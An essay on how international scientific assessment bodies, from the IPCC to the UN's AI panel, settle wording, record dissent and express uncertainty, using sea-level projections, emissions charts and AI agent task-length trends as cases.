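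No government approves the International AI Safety Report. The rules for its first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair final authority over the content, "including wording". Experts nominated by countries see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's complaint about the tone was. This process is quick and lets the writers keep findings that a government dislikes. But only the nominees have a right to a printed dissent, so a scientist in the writing group who lost an argument with the chair would have no guarantee that the report would record the disagreement. Countries also never agree to the final text, although they advise on it.

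The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) relies on agreement among its own members. In a disclaimer to its report, it describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that it expects no member to endorse every point. The General Assembly didn't specify how members should make decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves, whereas all member governments set the rules at the IPCC and IPBES. The UN Panel's arrangement has been the fastest so far. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. Because no government signed the report, governments are free to praise or ignore it.

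Morse and colleagues at Oxford proposed an elected council of 40 states. To balance speed with consent, they would let the experts' draft stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any single state could add a dissenting footnote, and councils representing industry and civil society could do so if their members were unanimous. The experts would be expected to include every credible position.

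If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could protect a sentence that the other 26 wanted to delete. But if consensus failed, the final report would need the same two-thirds majority, so 14 states could also block the whole report. A group too small to rewrite a finding could still threaten to vote against the report unless the experts dropped that finding. The footnotes would give such a group an easier way to object, and would probably work well for one or two unhappy governments. But if 15 states attached footnotes to the same paragraph, readers might reasonably conclude that it had no political backing.

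| Procedure | Who settles the wording | Where dissent appears | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, line by line | In the text, in recorded comments | Six to seven years a cycle |
| IPBES | Governments, usually in less detail | Mostly in the text | About three years |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Footnotes or appendix, for country nominees | About a year |
| UN Panel | Its 40 members, by broad consensus | A general disclaimer | Four months for the first report |
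| Oxford proposal | Experts, unless two-thirds of 40 states object | Footnotes by states and advisory councils | One year planned |

### The sea-level range that left out the ice

The choice of quantity to report also affects what a body can agree on. In 2007 the IPCC's fourth assessment projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica flowing faster into the sea, but the models of the time couldn't reproduce this. The IPCC saw no sound way to quantify it, so it left rapid changes in ice flow out of the range and stated this in the heading above the numbers. It added in the text that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow sped up in proportion to warming, and that it could not rule out larger increases.

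An engineer who designed a sea wall from the headline range would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case, although the report's text allowed for 79 and possibly more. The 2001 assessment had given 9 to 88 centimetres, so anyone who compared only the headlines would have seen the worst case fall by 29 centimetres while scientists were becoming more worried about ice.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that the published numbers then became anchors in policymakers' minds. They thought governments by then needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than another consensus. They also warned that agreement among models with similar structures can produce too much confidence. They recommended giving evidence from observations and past climates as much weight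 as model results, and formally asking experts for their own estimates.

The IPCC's 2007 report was open about the limits of its sea-level projections. It gave the rise that its models reproduced and its contributors could agree on, but engineers needed the highest rise worth preparing for. The IPCC's 2021 report gave both. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 63 centimetres to just over a metre by 2100, and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres couldn't be ruled out.

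The UN Panel faced a similar choice over economic forecasts and handled it fairly well. It cites a large survey of economists and other forecasters, whose median estimate of AI's contribution to American productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030. It also gives far lower estimates and a full-automation scenario, in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero. If the Panel had insisted on one agreed number, it would probably have published only the 1.2%. But it doesn't state how likely it considers the full-automation scenario, so a finance ministry can't tell whether to plan for it.

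### Emissions by income group

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's income groups, and much of the recent growth in emissions was in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. Some governments objected, and the figures were removed from the summary. The world total and the breakdowns by gas and by economic sector stayed in. The longer technical summary and the chapters kept the income groups.

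The dispute was more about how countries were grouped than about the data. The UN climate convention of 1992 divides countries into industrialised ones, which took on stronger duties, and the rest. A year before the Paris negotiations, a chart by income could look like a proposal for a new division. Such a chart also depends on choices unrelated to emissions. Suppose the middle-income group emits 30 units and the rich group 20, and then a country that emits 5 moves into the rich group. Both groups now emit 25. The rich group's emissions appear to have risen by a quarter, although no country's emissions have increased.

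Several of the report's authors discussed the episode in *Science* that summer, in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, 2014) and *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014). Drawing such a chart can be a political choice even when a scientist can defend every bar in it. Yoshua Bengio, the UN Panel's other co-chair, told reporters that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as a reason to keep governments out of the text. Keeping them out prevents deletions like the one in Berlin, but it leaves the scientists to choose the groupings, which supports McNeil's argument that the Panel's questions are political as well as scientific.

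### AI figures that name countries and firms

No government approves the UN Panel's text, so the Panel can publish comparisons that governments might remove in a session like the one in Berlin. It reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States therefore leads China by 1.7 to 1 in total, and by about 7 to 1 per person, given populations of roughly 340 million and 1.4 billion. In a line-by-line session, a government would have reason to argue for one ratio or the other, or for a sentence that mentions only "a small number of countries".

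Even without such a session, the Panel leaves out some place names. It places the chip-machine maker ASML "in Europe" and the chip maker TSMC "in East Asia", but Nvidia in the United States. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims, and naming the island could have started a dispute that had little to do with AI. In a box on elections, the Panel describes cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" without naming the country. It mentions Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote.

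The Panel also treats firms unevenly. It names Nvidia for its market share, five cloud companies for their spending, and Anthropic for the software flaws its model discovered, but it names no company in its account of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after intense exchanges with a chatbot. Lawsuits may well explain the omission. Still, readers who learn which firms are large and technically strong don't learn which firms' products feature in the worst cases. Four of the Panel's 40 members hold primary positions at big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so a written rule on when to name a company would protect those members as well as readers. For instance, the Panel could name a firm whenever a court, a regulator or the firm itself has put the facts on record.

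A body can also reduce the pressure on any one chart by publishing two defensible groupings side by side and putting the country-level data in an annex. In Berlin, the figures remained available in the annexes and chapters.

### The IPCC's words for doubt

Ordinary words for uncertainty are vague. The UN Panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and a reader could take "may" to mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. The IPCC uses calibrated language, a set of fixed terms that every chapter must apply in the same way. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current system in the IPCC's guidance note for authors on the consistent treatment of uncertainties.

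One set of terms expresses *confidence* in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement across it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the highest levels. No formula converts the ratings into a level, so authors have to write a traceable account of how they reached it.

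The other set expresses *likelihood*, the probability of an outcome. Authors normally use it only when they have high confidence and can quantify the uncertainty.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Likelihood and confidence need separate scales, as the example of a coin shows. Anyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. If the coin might be bent and nobody has tossed it, 50% may still be the best estimate, but confidence in it is very low. A government should treat the two cases differently, because a few tosses would improve only the second estimate.

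Summaries also rarely explain how likelihoods combine across findings. If a report contains ten independent findings that each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A report with ten "very likely" findings will therefore often contain at least one wrong finding, even if each likelihood is accurate.

Assessors of AI can adopt the confidence scale now, but they will seldom be able to use the likelihood scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios rather than explicit probabilities, and that experts disagree about both how to structure the scenarios and what values to put into them. In such cases, it would be more honest to write "low confidence" and give the reason than to write "unlikely", which means a probability of 0 to 33% that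 no analysis supports.

### What readers make of the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers apply them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers to read sentences from the 2007 assessment and estimate the probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Giving them a table of definitions helped much less than printing the numerical range inside the sentence.

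In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pattern was much the same everywhere, and putting numbers beside the words again brought readers closer to the intended meaning. This matters for the UN Panel, which publishes in six languages, because translators have to find an equivalent for "likely" in each language but can leave "66–100%" unchanged.

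Readers have more trouble with negative terms. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2012), in *Never say "not"*, reanalysed the first study and found that people's estimates were further from the definition, and varied more, for "very unlikely" than for "very likely". This matters particularly for AI risk reports, which cover many rare and severe outcomes. For example, a report could say "it is very unlikely that an AI system will help someone cause a pandemic by 2030 (0–10%)" or "there is up to a 10% chance that one will". Both sentences give the same hypothetical range, but many readers would find only the second alarming. An assessment body could print both forms for its few gravest risks.

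### Rewriting one statement

One sentence in the UN Panel's executive summary shows how much a few added details can do. It puts the doubling time for agents' software tasks at "four to seven months" but leaves out the study's name, the 50% success rate and the reason for the range. For the report due in 2027, the Panel could write:

> METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates how long a software task the best agents can finish half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and about every 4.6 months from then to early 2026. Other task sets and starting dates give doubling times of three to five months for the recent period. On tests of this kind, task length is doubling in less than a year (*high confidence*) and faster than before 2024 (*medium confidence*). The tests cover self-contained tasks that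 a program can mark, so there is *low confidence* that agents are improving as fast on open-ended work or on work that needs high reliability.

The Panel would also have to publish its reasons for the three confidence levels. High confidence in the growth is reasonable because METR's task sets, a separate set of machine-learning problems and OpenAI's records of real research tasks all give doubling times well under a year at 50% success. Confidence in the acceleration is only medium because the measures that show it share many models, and its size depends on the starting date. Confidence in the last finding is low because the evidence is limited and conflicting. In OpenAI's data, for example, the task length at 80% success hardly grew between March and October 2026.

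The statement describes the past, so it does not use the likelihood scale. To forecast whether task length will at least double again within a year, the Panel could ask each member privately for a probability and publish the spread of answers.

The new version is several times as long as the old one, which is a drawback in an executive summary. A shorter version would keep the most important limits: "On METR's software tests, the length of task that the best agents finish half the time has doubled about every five months since late 2024; it is unclear how far this applies to open-ended work." This is hardly longer than the Panel's sentence and omits the misleading range.

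### Did the UN Panel smooth over disagreement?

Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement. They regard disagreement among forty experts from many disciplines and regions as normal, and think showing it is a large part of an independent panel's purpose. They ask the Panel to adopt calibrated language and to publish its threshold for consensus, its approach to minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert comments.

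Ressa described the same process differently to reporters. She said that bringing 40 scientists to agreement doesn't push a text towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The National also reported her as saying that the Panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. If so, consensus worked as a quality filter, which is valuable in a report written in six weeks by 40 people who had never worked together.

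Her description of the report's contents as "the minimum we all agree on" conflicts with the disclaimer, which allows any member to disagree with any point. Nobody outside the Panel can tell whether a given finding had 40 supporters or 25. A consensus rule removes contested benefits along with contested dangers, so the result is a floor for both. In the report, the Panel calls some benchmark results "a floor, not a ceiling", but Ressa applied the phrase to the whole report only at the press briefing. Someone who reads only the report could therefore treat it as the Panel's best estimate, as the engineer might have treated the 59 centimetres.

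The evidence that the Panel smooths over disagreement varies by chapter. In the economy chapter, the Panel gives forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and names the assumptions behind them. A footnote explains that most of the disagreement among the surveyed experts was about how labour markets will absorb AI, not about whether AI will advance. Bengio told reporters nearly the opposite, that economists typically reach different conclusions because they picture AI's future differently. The chapter on AI science is much less open. Its possible long-term trajectories include "self-improving agents" and "exponential acceleration of the technology". It mentions shortages of energy and data that hamper steady progress, but describes no future in which progress stalls.

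At the briefing, by contrast, Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, that he saw no evidence for this, and that companies could still "hit a wall" the next month. Others expect the exponential trend to continue, and he described himself as agnostic about how soon AI might accelerate its own development. Bengio and colleagues had likewise written in the 2026 Safety Report that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The Panel probably left this range out of its report because it was rushed or wanted short bullet points. Tucker and colleagues are still right about that chapter, and a sentence from the Safety Report would have fixed it.

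In September, Bengio told reporters that people should separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it, where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times. The next report could be organised around this distinction. The Panel's brief on loss of control follows it. According to the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Panel neither predicts a severe loss of control in the brief nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. The same release includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but does not show how many members would put it that way or how confident they are. Separating known from extrapolated findings is useful, but the report also needs to give the competing views on the extrapolated ones and the reasons for each.

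### Does showing disagreement cost trust?

The Panel worries that if it reports disagreement and uncertainty, a government that dislikes a finding will quote the dissenting footnote, and the public may conclude that the experts know nothing. Researchers have tested part of this fear and found that whether it is justified depends on the kind of uncertainty.

Reporting uncertainty as a numerical range does little harm to public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with nearly 6,000 people, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced it more. In *Acknowledging uncertainty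 impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019), Americans trusted scientists more when a prediction of sea-level rise gave a best and a worst case as well as the most likely figure. The gain disappeared when the message also stressed that storm surges made the full consequences impossible to predict.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compared dozens of experiments and found that error ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive effects, while messages about disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest scientific dissent lowered Americans' support for environmental policy.

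These findings support printing ranges almost everywhere. They are weaker evidence for hiding disputes, because the experiments mostly measure how members of the public respond to a single reading. Officials read these reports with advisers and will often know about a dispute already. The experiments also can't show how readers react when they discover years later that a body overstated its certainty. The IPCC did this in its 2007 assessment, which gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The claim lacked sound evidence, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures that year. It recommended that authors record the range of scientific views they had considered, including properly documented alternatives, and put numbers beside the words for likelihood.

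The safest way to show a dispute is probably to state its limits, as Howe and colleagues did with sea level. On whether AI will speed up its own development, the Panel could state the two or three positions its members hold, how many hold each, the main reason for each and the observation that would change their minds. The counts would describe only these 40 people, whom the UN selected partly for geographic balance, so the Panel would have to warn readers not to treat them as a poll of the field. But a delegate who wanted to quote the minority would have to quote its size as well.
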